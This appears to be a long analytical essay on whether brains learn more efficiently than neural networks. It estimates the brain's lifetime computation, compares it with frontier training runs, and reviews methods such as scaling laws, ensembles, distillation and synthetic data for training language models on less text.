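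The number of images a chick learns from is uncertain. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a brain learns from ten images a second and that a chick sleeps half the time. A chick would then get about 3 million images in its first week. The transformers trained on 80,000 images, equivalent to roughly four hours of a chick's life, and went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million. By this estimate, they used about a fortieth as many distinct images as a chick gets in a week, but nearly three times as many counting repeats. The chicks might have needed much less than a week, because their tests began only in the second week.

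The task was also easier for the networks in one respect, because the chicks got no labels. The researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output, using labelled images of both objects. When they replaced the classifier with one that needed no labels, most of the networks could still tell the objects apart.

Built-in structure accounts for part of the result in some networks. The 2024 study also tested convolutional networks, and one with 34 layers scored 76.1% before any training, where guessing gives 50%. A 10-layer network started at 60.1% and reached 88.9% after training. A four-layer network started near chance, at 52.5%, and reached 77.2%. A suitable architecture can therefore replace much of the learning, but training on one object was enough even for a network that started near chance.

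The variety of views seems to matter more than the number of objects. *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) found that untrained transformers grouped new objects by colour, while transformers trained in a similar one-object world grouped them by shape. The networks did not learn to group objects by shape when the researchers limited where the virtual animal could look or move. An animal gets varied views just by moving around, whereas a collection of unrelated photographs contains few views of any one object.

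Chicks hatch with some visual preferences. *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain* describes a study in which newly hatched chicks spent more time near a screen showing two hens approaching each other than near one showing them back to back. But a network trained with ordinary gradient descent can learn to recognise an object from a chick's surroundings without starting with any such preference. For this narrow visual skill, there is no sign that networks need more varied surroundings than an animal does.

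### Twenty hours at the wheel

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, according to Dwarkesh Podcast. At 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. Developers train self-driving systems on billions of miles of data, according to the LessWrong essay on unfair comparisons. One billion miles is 1.7 million times the teenager's practice. Waymo (2023), which runs driverless taxis, wrote that its cars cover a human lifetime of driving in days, and in minutes in simulation.

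According to the essay, nobody who learns to drive in a few dozen hours starts from nothing. A new driver has spent nearly two decades learning how objects move, what people are likely to do and how to steer a body or a bicycle. The driving lessons are more like fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained network on a smaller, specialised set of examples.

Counting those years makes the ratio much smaller. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Driving a billion miles at 30 miles an hour takes 33 million hours, about 360 times as long. Dwarkesh Podcast puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude even with the 16 years included, which would require roughly 3 to 30 billion miles. These totals measure the driving that companies have recorded or simulated, which may be more than a system needs in order to learn. NVIDIA offers developers a dataset of 80,000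 hours of driving, slightly less than the teenager's waking life, but there is no evidence that it would be enough to produce a human-level driver.

Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of practice with Waymo's data is unfair. But he argues that no general learning algorithm known today could drive like a person after 30 hours in a real car, even if it had first spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. If one could, he says, somebody would already have done it, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. He concludes that the brain can do something no existing algorithm can, even with the same amount of data.

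The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer, which might be why nobody has built one. Even so, the estimate doesn't answer the challenge, because two years of continuous driving is almost 600 times as long as 30 hours and, by the essay's own account, a few algorithmic ideas are still missing.

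Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* comes closest to the experiment Byrnes describes. The company trained a model on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings to predict key presses and mouse movements. It then fine-tuned the model on less than an hour of driving, and the model steered a car around a block in San Francisco using arrow keys. Before fine-tuning, the model already predicted the right key out of three half the time, significantly better than a version that hadn't been trained on the screen recordings. General experience clearly transferred to driving. But steering around a block is far from human-level driving, and the full collection is as long as the waking lives of nearly 120 sixteen-year-olds combined.

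Byrnes's argument still stands, because earlier learning explains why the teenager needs so few driving lessons but not how 93,000 hours of ordinary life can produce such a useful prior. His point about what companies would already have done is weaker evidence than a failed experiment, since companies might have little interest in a model too large for a car's computer.

### Learning from the prompt

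Large language models can also learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if a prompt says that "zup 3" gives 6 and "zup 5" gives 10, then asks for "zup 8", a large model will answer 16, although "zup" is an invented word. The model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, apply the pattern in the examples to the new question.

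Like Ben, the model needs only two examples to pick out the doubling rule, because pretraining has already made that rule likely. In more useful cases from the LessWrong essay, models often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its manual once. The essay also cites rising scores on the ARC-AGI tests, which require finding an abstract rule that fits a few examples. It argues that the better a model's existing representations are, the fewer examples it needs.

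Gradient descent produced those representations, so it can build a learner that needs little data for a new task. It can also train that learner on the new task. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, keeps a trained model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to train a small number of extra ones, which can work with little data when the model is already good. Gradient descent therefore seems inefficient partly because training starts from random weights.

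In-context learning doesn't fully rule out gradient descent as a source of the difference, because it involves no gradient descent at the moment of learning, and what the model picks up is gone once the examples leave its input. Teaching a model lasting skills still seems to take a lot of expert work and practice. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, laboratories hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for each professional skill, even after pretraining. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. If prior knowledge were all that mattered, a pretrained model shouldn't need so much practice. Some of that practice probably goes into making the models reliable across millions of users, so it isn't a precise measure of how slowly they learn.

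Building the prior costs more than the learning that follows. In work that the BabyLM organisers cited, the circuits for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 19 to 38 times as many as a child hears by age 12. Developers can reuse the result of pretraining for many tasks, but a brain-inspired method that only sped up later learning would not reduce the cost of pretraining itself. Making training much cheaper therefore requires a cheaper way to acquire the prior.

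## How much computation does a human lifetime of learning take?

A person does acquire such a prior, using one brain over a few decades. The amount of computation we could save by copying how the brain learns depends on how much computation a brain does in that time.

### Counting spikes

Nobody can measure a brain's FLOP directly, because a brain doesn't do arithmetic on pairs of numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP per second a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks equally well. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. His main method was to count the signals that pass between neurons.

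A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses with other neurons. A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each one receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. The assumed rate is low because the brain's energy supply is limited. Lennie (2003) calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Some older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second at each synapse, which the brain's energy supply can't support.

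For each arriving spike, the computer must calculate its effect on the receiving neuron. In the simplest model, the spike raises or lowers that neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. That takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar (2010) allows 40 FLOP to reproduce this. The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires and how synapses change with learning. Carlsmith allows up to about 100 FLOP per spike for all of these calculations.

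Carlsmith's range for the whole brain, including learning, is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Estimates based on what parts of the brain do, instead of on spikes, give similar figures. Moravec scaled up from the computation needed to do what the retina does and got 10^14, while Drexler compared deep-learning systems with the brain functions they resemble and got 10^15. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain.

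All these figures are estimates of how much computation would be enough, not of the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that 100,000 bricks are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. The true requirement could also be higher than his range. Dettmers (2015) counted possible computations in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals, and reached 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith also counts no computation for a synapse while no spike is arriving. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP per second, even at 1 FLOP per update. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, which real machines often can't.

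### A billion seconds

A brain learns while it runs, so the computation in a lifetime of learning is the brain's computing speed multiplied by its age. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second, becoming a competent adult takes about 10^24 FLOP.

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of Carlsmith's ranges are about 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike, which give the same total. The table shows how the total changes when one input moves to an end of its range and the others stay at their midpoints.

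| Input | Low value | Lifetime FLOP | High value | Lifetime FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^23 | 10^15 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 3 × 10^23 | 1 | 3 × 10^24 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10^23 | 100 | 10^25 |
| All three together | | 10^22 | | 10^26 |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any of them causes a tenfold error in the total. Choosing a different age matters much less, since stopping at 15 only halves the total. Carlsmith considers an average of 10 spikes per second possible but unlikely. With the other inputs at their middle values, that rate would raise the total to 3 × 10^25.

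### Compared with the largest training runs

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates how much computation developers used to train well-known models. The last column below shows each estimate divided by 10^24 FLOP, the assumed computation in a human lifetime.

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
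| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 210 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 350 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 500 |

Some of these estimates are rough. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI infers the computation from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its two published figures for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of three. These uncertainties are still small compared with Carlsmith's range, whose ends differ by a factor of 10,000.

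Less is known about the models of 2026. Epoch AI's current summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, and estimates that computation for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. If the largest runs followed that trend, one in mid-2026 would have used around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2,500 lifetimes. But new models don't always use more computation than older ones. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has disclosed that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the later stages of training. A reply says this covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

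If 10^15 FLOP per second is right, a perfect copy of the brain's way of learning would therefore use about 500 times less computation than training Grok 4. It would use at most about 100 times less than a typical Claude model of 2026, and about 3 times less than Kimi K2. Carlsmith's whole range gives a reduction of between 5 and 50,000 times relative to Grok 4. To demonstrate a millionfold reduction, a brain would have to run on 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, which is 20 times below the bottom of that range. If it needs 5 × 10^17, there would be no reduction.

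These savings are much smaller than the gap in data because the brain does far more computation per word. The largest version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens and used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.5 × 10^12 per token. A person who takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood, and whose brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time, uses 5 × 10^15 per token. In the earlier notation, the data multiplier k is 75,000, the computation multiplier per sample m is 2,000, and the net saving k/m is only about 38. This calculation overstates how much computation the brain uses for language, since most of the brain handles seeing, moving and everything else. If only a tenth of the computation goes into language, the saving is about 380.

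Like the ratios for data, these ratios compare learners with different abilities. Even with existing methods, training a model to have only a person's range of knowledge might take less computation than training Grok 4 did.

### Cotra's factor of a thousand

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used his work in a draft report on when AI might transform the world. The lifetime anchor, one of her ways of estimating the training computation needed, starts from the same 10^24 FLOP. Byrnes explains in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that she multiplies this by a factor centred on 1,000 because she expects machines to be less efficient than brains. The result is centred on 10^27 FLOP, twice what Grok 4's training used.

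Cotra included this factor partly because many existing models already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. She also drew on a comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts, which found that inventions typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Even with the factor, she gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She argued that companies could already have afforded a training run of about that size, but none had produced a transformative system.

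Byrnes objects that the comparison with inventions counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's conversion from spikes to FLOP already allows for the inefficiency of doing a brain's work on a computer. Byrnes roughly estimates that ordinary chips running at 10^15 FLOP per second would draw about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much power as a brain. Multiplying by another thousand because machines are generally less efficient than organisms would make no sense.

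He thinks the right factor is well below one. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in nanoseconds, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication would take it vastly longer. Simulating neurons is like simulating the transistors. For example, some circuits of neurons only produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace a 30-neuron circuit of this kind with one line of code that computes a sine wave.

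The double-counting objection is sound, but it doesn't answer Cotra's point about data. Today's models do need far more data than people, and processing it takes more computation. Byrnes avoids this problem by assuming that someone has found the brain's learning algorithm, which would presumably need as little data as the brain does. The factor for a faithful copy is then one or less, but his argument doesn't address how close to a faithful copy anyone will get. He also replies that the companies that could have paid for such a run couldn't have used an algorithm nobody knows.

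### One gaming card

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, puts the brain's needs in the lower part of Carlsmith's range. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because the higher estimate seems to be based on every neuron having as many connections as the large cells of the cortex. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is closer to the truth than 1, and that 1 FLOP per spike is enough. He concludes that 10^14 FLOP per second is a very conservative upper limit. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs slightly less than that, at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second.

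The card also has to hold what a person knows. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it contains 100 times as much knowledge of words and facts as any human, so one person's knowledge of this kind would take about 1 gigabyte. He assumes it occupies about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would store around 10 gigabytes, or just under 100 billion bits. The card could read all of it 100 times a second. A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes, and Byrnes suspects that even this rate is too high.

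In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. The new limit exceeds the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090, but Byrnes still gave a 75% chance that a PC with one of these graphics cards could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, a few years after researchers learn how to build such an AI.

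He extends this to training. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. He cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the ratio for current AI systems might be several hundred million. If the ratio for a brain-like algorithm is about 20, hardware that can run the system can also train it.

Twenty years of learning at 10^14 FLOP per second is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take 24 years on one RTX 4090. A thousand cards could do it in about nine days if the learning can be split among them. Byrnes would divide the computation by perhaps another 100 because the algorithm could be programmed directly instead of by simulating neurons, which would cut the time on one card to three months. He says he offers no justification for that number.

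The extra factor of 100 matters a great deal for the boldest claims. At 10^14 FLOP per second, a 30-year lifetime takes 10^23 FLOP, 5,000 times less than training Grok 4 took. The saving reaches 500,000 times only with the extra factor.

### Zeros, memory and synapses

A reader who commented on Byrnes's post accepted the figure of 10^14 spikes per second but disagreed that a single graphics card would be enough. Graphics cards get their speed from multiplying large, full tables of numbers. Most pairs of neurons in a brain are not connected, and most synapses are silent at any moment, so a table of their activity would be mostly zeros, which the card would multiply anyway. The commenter estimates that the table would need at least ten entries for every real synapse, updated 100 times a second. That comes to 10^17 FLOP per second, or 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime, which is a fifth of the computation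 used to train Grok 4. Carlsmith regards the wasted multiplications as an engineering problem, and some newer chips aim to skip them, but on today's graphics cards they could cancel most of the saving in computation.

The same commenter raised memory speed as a problem. Graphics cards work best when they fetch a weight once and use it on many inputs. A single brain has only one stream of experience, so the card would use each fetched weight for just one calculation. That would require moving about 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can move 10^12, so it would take about 100 cards. Training on many streams at once would ease the problem, if a brain-like algorithm allowed it.

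Another commenter allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses, which comes to 68 terabytes, or the memory of nearly 3,000 cards. Byrnes answers that the brain has far more synapses than facts to store. For instance, each patch of the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas a convolutional network reuses one detector. But he concedes that spare capacity may help a brain learn by letting it keep track of many unlikely hypotheses until the evidence favours one. He expects a learner to need that capacity less than 1% of the time, but says memory could be a serious constraint if he is wrong.

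The first commenter also compared GPT-3 with only the parts of the cortex that handle language. By this estimate, those parts use between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP while a person grows up, which is 30 to 300 times less than GPT-3's training took. The commenter attributes the difference to the brain's size rather than to a better algorithm. On this view, the brain behaves like a much larger network trained on much less data, and extra size can make up for missing data. Both figures are guesses, but they both cover language alone, and they again differ by a factor in the tens or hundreds.

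### What evolution already paid for

The estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime leaves out the evolution of the brain. Cotra's evolution anchor is based on the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems over the whole of their evolution. Including even a small part of this would make the human total larger than Grok 4's. Training Grok 4 took as much computation as 500 human lifetimes, so if evolving the brain's learning algorithm took the equivalent of a million lifetimes, the total would be 2,000 times what Grok 4 used.

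Whether to include evolution's computation depends on how much of its search researchers would have to repeat. Byrnes argues that human intelligence needs some innate fine-tuning, for example of the network's layout and learning rates, but possibly no more than a small team could work out by trial and error. Zador's genomic bottleneck offers some support for this, because whatever evolution found has to fit into a short description, the genome. But even a short description can take a lot of searching to find, and nobody has measured how much this one would take.

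Developers' training figures similarly leave out the computation spent on experiments. Epoch AI counts only a model's final training run, and notes that GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 with experiments included, although its final run was smaller. A laboratory that found the brain's algorithm would have to do the search only once and could then use the result in every later run.

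## Does learning from less data make training cheaper?

A laboratory can train a network on less data without knowing how the brain learns, for example by making the network larger, repeating the text or having a model generate more text. Researchers have tested these methods on language models, mostly on a small scale, and measured both how much data they save and how much computation they add.

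### Trading data for size

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at the AI company DeepMind, trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss. For a language model it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, each read once. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the added loss from having a finite network, and B/D^b is the added loss from having finite data. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as the network and the data grow.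 Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that Hoffmann's team trained to test it.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a mistake in the original coefficients. They recovered about 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The program that Hoffmann's team used for fitting had stopped too early, as a member of that team later confirmed. The corrected formula is

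L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

It implies that the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the results of two other methods Hoffmann's team had used. The original coefficients implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the team's advice on how to divide computation between model size and data.

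Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected coefficients, its size penalty is 0.081 and its data penalty is 0.075, for a loss of 1.974. If only half as much text were available, the data penalty would grow by a factor of 2^0.3658, or 1.29, to 0.097. To keep the loss the same, the size penalty would have to fall to 0.060, which requires a network 2.44 times as large. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training this larger network on half the text would take 2.44/2 = 1.22 times as much computation. The table repeats this calculation for smaller amounts of text.

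| Training tokens | Parameters needed for the same loss | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 1 |
| 700 billion (half) | 170 billion | 1.2 times |
| 350 billion (a quarter) | 1 trillion | 3.7 times |
| 280 billion (a fifth) | 3.4 trillion | 9.6 times |
| 190 billion (1/7.4) | infinite | infinite |

With a quarter of the text, the data multiplier k is 4 and the computation multiplier m is 14.9, so the net saving k/m is 0.27 and the run takes nearly four times as much computation. Chinchilla's combination of size and data was already close to the one that takes the least computation to reach its loss, so a large change in either direction takes more. Small changes add very little, and using a quarter less text would add only about 2%.

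A larger network can save only a limited amount of text because it can remove only the size penalty. Once that penalty is gone, the data penalty can roughly double, which corresponds to 7.4 times less text. The original coefficients give a limit of 5.2, so the exact number is uncertain. But for a model of any size that starts near the cheapest combination of size and text, the corrected formula gives a limit of about 7.

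### Are brains efficient because they are large?

A brain may need so little data because it is so large. If a synapse counts as a parameter, a human brain has roughly 250 to 2,500 times as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion. The idea makes evolutionary sense, since an animal can experience only so much in a lifetime, while extra synapses require only energy.

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much less text a larger network would need. The largest Llama 3.1 model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. According to the formula, an infinitely large network could reach the same loss with 11 times less text, but a person takes in about 75,000 times less, or about 200 million tokens. With that little text, the data penalty alone is 1.92, so even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 3.73. A network with 63 million parameters trained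 on 1.3 billion tokens has about the same loss, and it is far too weak to hold a sensible conversation.

Size could explain more when the artificial network is small and trained for a long time. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the ceiling rises to about 170. A network that has to fit in a car's computer may therefore need much more data than a brain partly because it is much smaller.

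However, these calculations apply the formula far outside the range of the runs used to fit it. Hoffmann's team trained transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A person has at least 500,000 synapses for every token of language. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted worst in the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. Those runs had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar computation, so ordinary training may do even worse than the formula predicts at the brain's ratio of synapses to tokens.

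The formula also adds the two penalties separately, so the benefit it predicts from extra data doesn't depend on the size of the network. *Skaling* (2026) tested a version in which size and data interact. On one large collection of training runs, that version cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds. The ceilings of 7 and 11 are therefore approximate.

Byrnes accepts that the size explanation is coherent but thinks it is wrong, because brains differ from language models in many other ways, such as learning continuously and planning with a model of the world. The formula describes transformers trained in the usual way, so it can't show whether he is right. It does suggest that enlarging such a transformer would reduce the data it needs by a factor of around ten. If the brain's size reduces the data it needs by a factor of thousands, the brain must be using a learning method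 that benefits much more from size, and researchers would still have to discover that method.

### Reading the same text many times

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model reads each token once. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with a fixed 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. With ordinary training, more passes over the text and larger networks helped only up to a point. Then the networks overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text that didn't carry over to new text, and the loss on new text rose. The best model trained this way reached a loss of 3.75.

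The researchers then strengthened weight decay, a common form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing it. The best setting for their larger networks was about 30 times the usual one. With the best setting for each size, loss kept falling as networks grew, and a fitted curve predicted a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large network.

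Training an ensemble of several networks and averaging their predictions worked better still. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so averaging cancels some of their individual errors. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks did better than the estimated limit for one infinitely large network. The estimated loss for an infinite number of infinitely large networks is 3.17, and the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it.

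Nobody can train that ensemble, so 5.17 is an extrapolated limit. The later version of *Pre-training under infinite compute* gives figures for models the researchers trained. A single network with 1.4 billion parameters needed 2.09 times less data than the ordinary method, and five such networks together needed 3.75 times less.

The five networks also took more computation than the method they beat. In the group's usual recipe for ensembles, each network of this size makes 16 passes over the text. The best ordinary model had 600 million parameters and made four passes. An ordinary model of the same kind with 3.75 times as much text would use about a twelfth of the ensemble's computation, or about a fifth if it also grew to 1.4 billion parameters. By this estimate, the ensemble reduces the data needed by a factor of nearly four but takes 5 to 12 times as much computation to train.

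The finished model doesn't have to be large, though. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight networks generate text, then trained a single network of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The smaller model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of the ensemble's size.

### Thirteen times less data, at a price

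Slowrun is a public contest based on the same question. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, slightly less than the most a child hears by age 12, and may use unlimited computation. The entry with the lowest loss on new text wins. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) combined three methods and trained networks of 1.8 billion parameters on this text, making up to 960 passes in total.

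- *Snapshots.* Training a whole ensemble from scratch is expensive, so q0 takes many members from each training run. It makes large changes to the weights at the start of a cycle and progressively smaller ones until the network settles. It then saves a copy, or snapshot, and starts again with large changes, which push the network towards a different solution. Each cycle covers two passes over the text.
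- *Chain distillation.* Each new snapshot learns from the text and from the probabilities that the previous snapshot assigned to every possible next token. Those probabilities contain more information than the text alone, for instance that "sofa" would have been nearly as good as "couch". Without this step, the loss after 256 passes rose from 3.003 to 3.028.
- *Learned weighting.* The researchers set aside about 132,000 tokens and used them to decide how much each snapshot should count in the final average. When they kept only eight snapshots, just two were among the eight best individually. The others were worse on their own but made up for errors that the rest had in common.

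The contest converts a loss into a data multiplier by comparing it with the losses of nanochat, a small open-source language model, trained on larger amounts of the same kind of text. The 960-pass version of q0 reached a loss of 2.987. Nanochat needs about 1.29 billion tokens to reach the same loss, which is 12.9 times as much data as q0 used.

Based on the technical details in the paper, training takes an estimated 230 times as much computation as training a reference model of the same size that reads its text once. The 960 passes add up to 96 billion tokens, about 75 times as many as nanochat's 1.29 billion. The network has 30 layers, but each token goes through ten of them five times, so it passes through 70 layers. That multiplies the work per token by 2.3. After the first eight cycles, the previous snapshot must also process every token to provide its probabilities. A forward pass takes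 a third as much computation as a full training step, so this increases the total by nearly a third.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Total passes | Data multiplier | Computation relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 4 | 4 | 1 to 2.3 times |
| Eight separate networks, averaged | 256 | 10 | about 40 times |
| q0 | 256 | 12 | about 65 times |
| q0, scaled up | 960 | 12.9 | about 230 times |

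The first row has a range because the amount of compute depends on whether that network repeated its middle layers. The reference models are probably smaller than q0's network, in which case all these ratios should be higher.

Cutting the data fourfold adds little or nothing to the cost of training. Going from a fourfold to a tenfold saving takes roughly 20 to 40 times as much computation, and going from 12-fold to 12.9-fold multiplies the computation by another 3.5. The largest run has a k of 12.9 and an m of about 3,000, so it is far more expensive than training on more text, if more text is available.

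q0 compares better with the eight separate networks, matching their result after about 56 passes instead of 256. Allowing for the repeated layers and the extra work of distillation, q0 used about 2.6 times less computation. It therefore saves data with less computation than an ordinary ensemble, though both need much more than ordinary training on plentiful text.

The multipliers can also make small improvements look large. Nanochat improves slowly after training on a billion tokens, so the increase in the multiplier from 12 to 12.9 corresponds to a drop in loss of only 0.016. On three tests of science questions and everyday reasoning, the 960-pass version had a slightly higher average score than the 256-pass version, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

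These runs used around 3 × 10^13 FLOP on each distinct token. A person uses an estimated 5 × 10^15, over a hundred times more, so a brain may also get part of its sample efficiency by doing a lot of computation on each piece of data. But q0's thirteenfold saving is far smaller than the 75,000-fold gap between Llama 3.1 and a person, and more computation of this kind gives rapidly diminishing returns.

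### Having a model write more text

Another way to get more out of a fixed collection of text is to generate new documents from it. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of documents on related subjects, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements its method. They trained a model to write the second document when given the first, then applied it to the whole collection. For example, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines when given an account of San Diego coffeehouses. They trained the final model on the original and generated documents together.

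In the smaller of two experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, including generated text and 10 billion distinct tokens of real text. Its average accuracy on question-answering tests was 2.3 points higher than that of a model trained on the real text repeated 20 times. A model trained on 200 billion distinct tokens scored 5.5 points higher than the repeated-text model, so the generated text provided 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much data. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, as it often does, adding the generated text had the same effect as having about 3.5 times as much real text.

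All three models trained on the same number of tokens, but that count leaves out the computation needed to produce the generated documents. The model that writes them starts as a copy of one already trained on the same collection, so the method needs an earlier training run, followed by further training on the pairs. Generating the 75 billion tokens adds about an eighth of the final run's computation. If the earlier run is as long as the final one, the whole procedure takes more than twice as much computation as the final run alone.

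With 50 billion distinct tokens and a trillion in total, the generated text raised accuracy 48% as much as having about ten times as much real text did. But it improved the prediction of web text only a sixth as much. The method still works at a much larger scale than that of the other experiments on saving data, but how much it helps depends on the test.

An outside model can also write the text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to reword each document 32 times, which gave a data multiplier of 1.48. Inserting 32 short explanations into each document to connect one part to the next raised this to 1.80. Writing those explanations takes about six times as much computation as training the small baseline model. The multipliers also don't count the trillions of tokens that the Llama model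 had itself learned from. The researchers expect that a model trained only on the same limited text could eventually do the writing, but they haven't shown this in their setting.

### Patterns that contain no language

Some methods save both data and computation. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a network on moving patterns generated by cellular automata before training it on text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a rule. Their grid was 12 by 12, and each cell had one of ten states. A tiny neural network with random weights determined each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Every sequence had a different rule, so the language model could predict the next grid only by inferring the rule from the earlier ones.

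The researchers used a file-compression program to identify and discard sequences that were too regular. They trained models on 164 million tokens of the remaining patterns, then on ordinary text, mathematics or computer code. These models matched the final performance of ordinary models with 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens, including the pattern tokens. The network and the work per token stay the same, so computation falls by the same factor, apart from the small amount needed to generate the patterns. Unlike q0, this method makes the whole run cheaper.

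Training on the patterns seems to give the network a useful prior. Training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, ten times as many tokens as the patterns contained, helped less. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers to random weights after the training on patterns. Some attention components look for earlier occurrences of the current token, which is part of how a network learns from examples in a prompt. After training on the patterns, the network had 22 times as many of these components as a network with random weights.

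The speedup on educational web text grew from 1.3 to 1.6 as the model grew from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters and the training text from 32 to 98 billion tokens. That is encouraging, but frontier models train on hundreds of times more text. The effect on reasoning was also modest. With 32 attempts per problem, a model with 1.6 billion parameters solved 37.9% of a set of school mathematics problems with the patterns and 36.6% without them.

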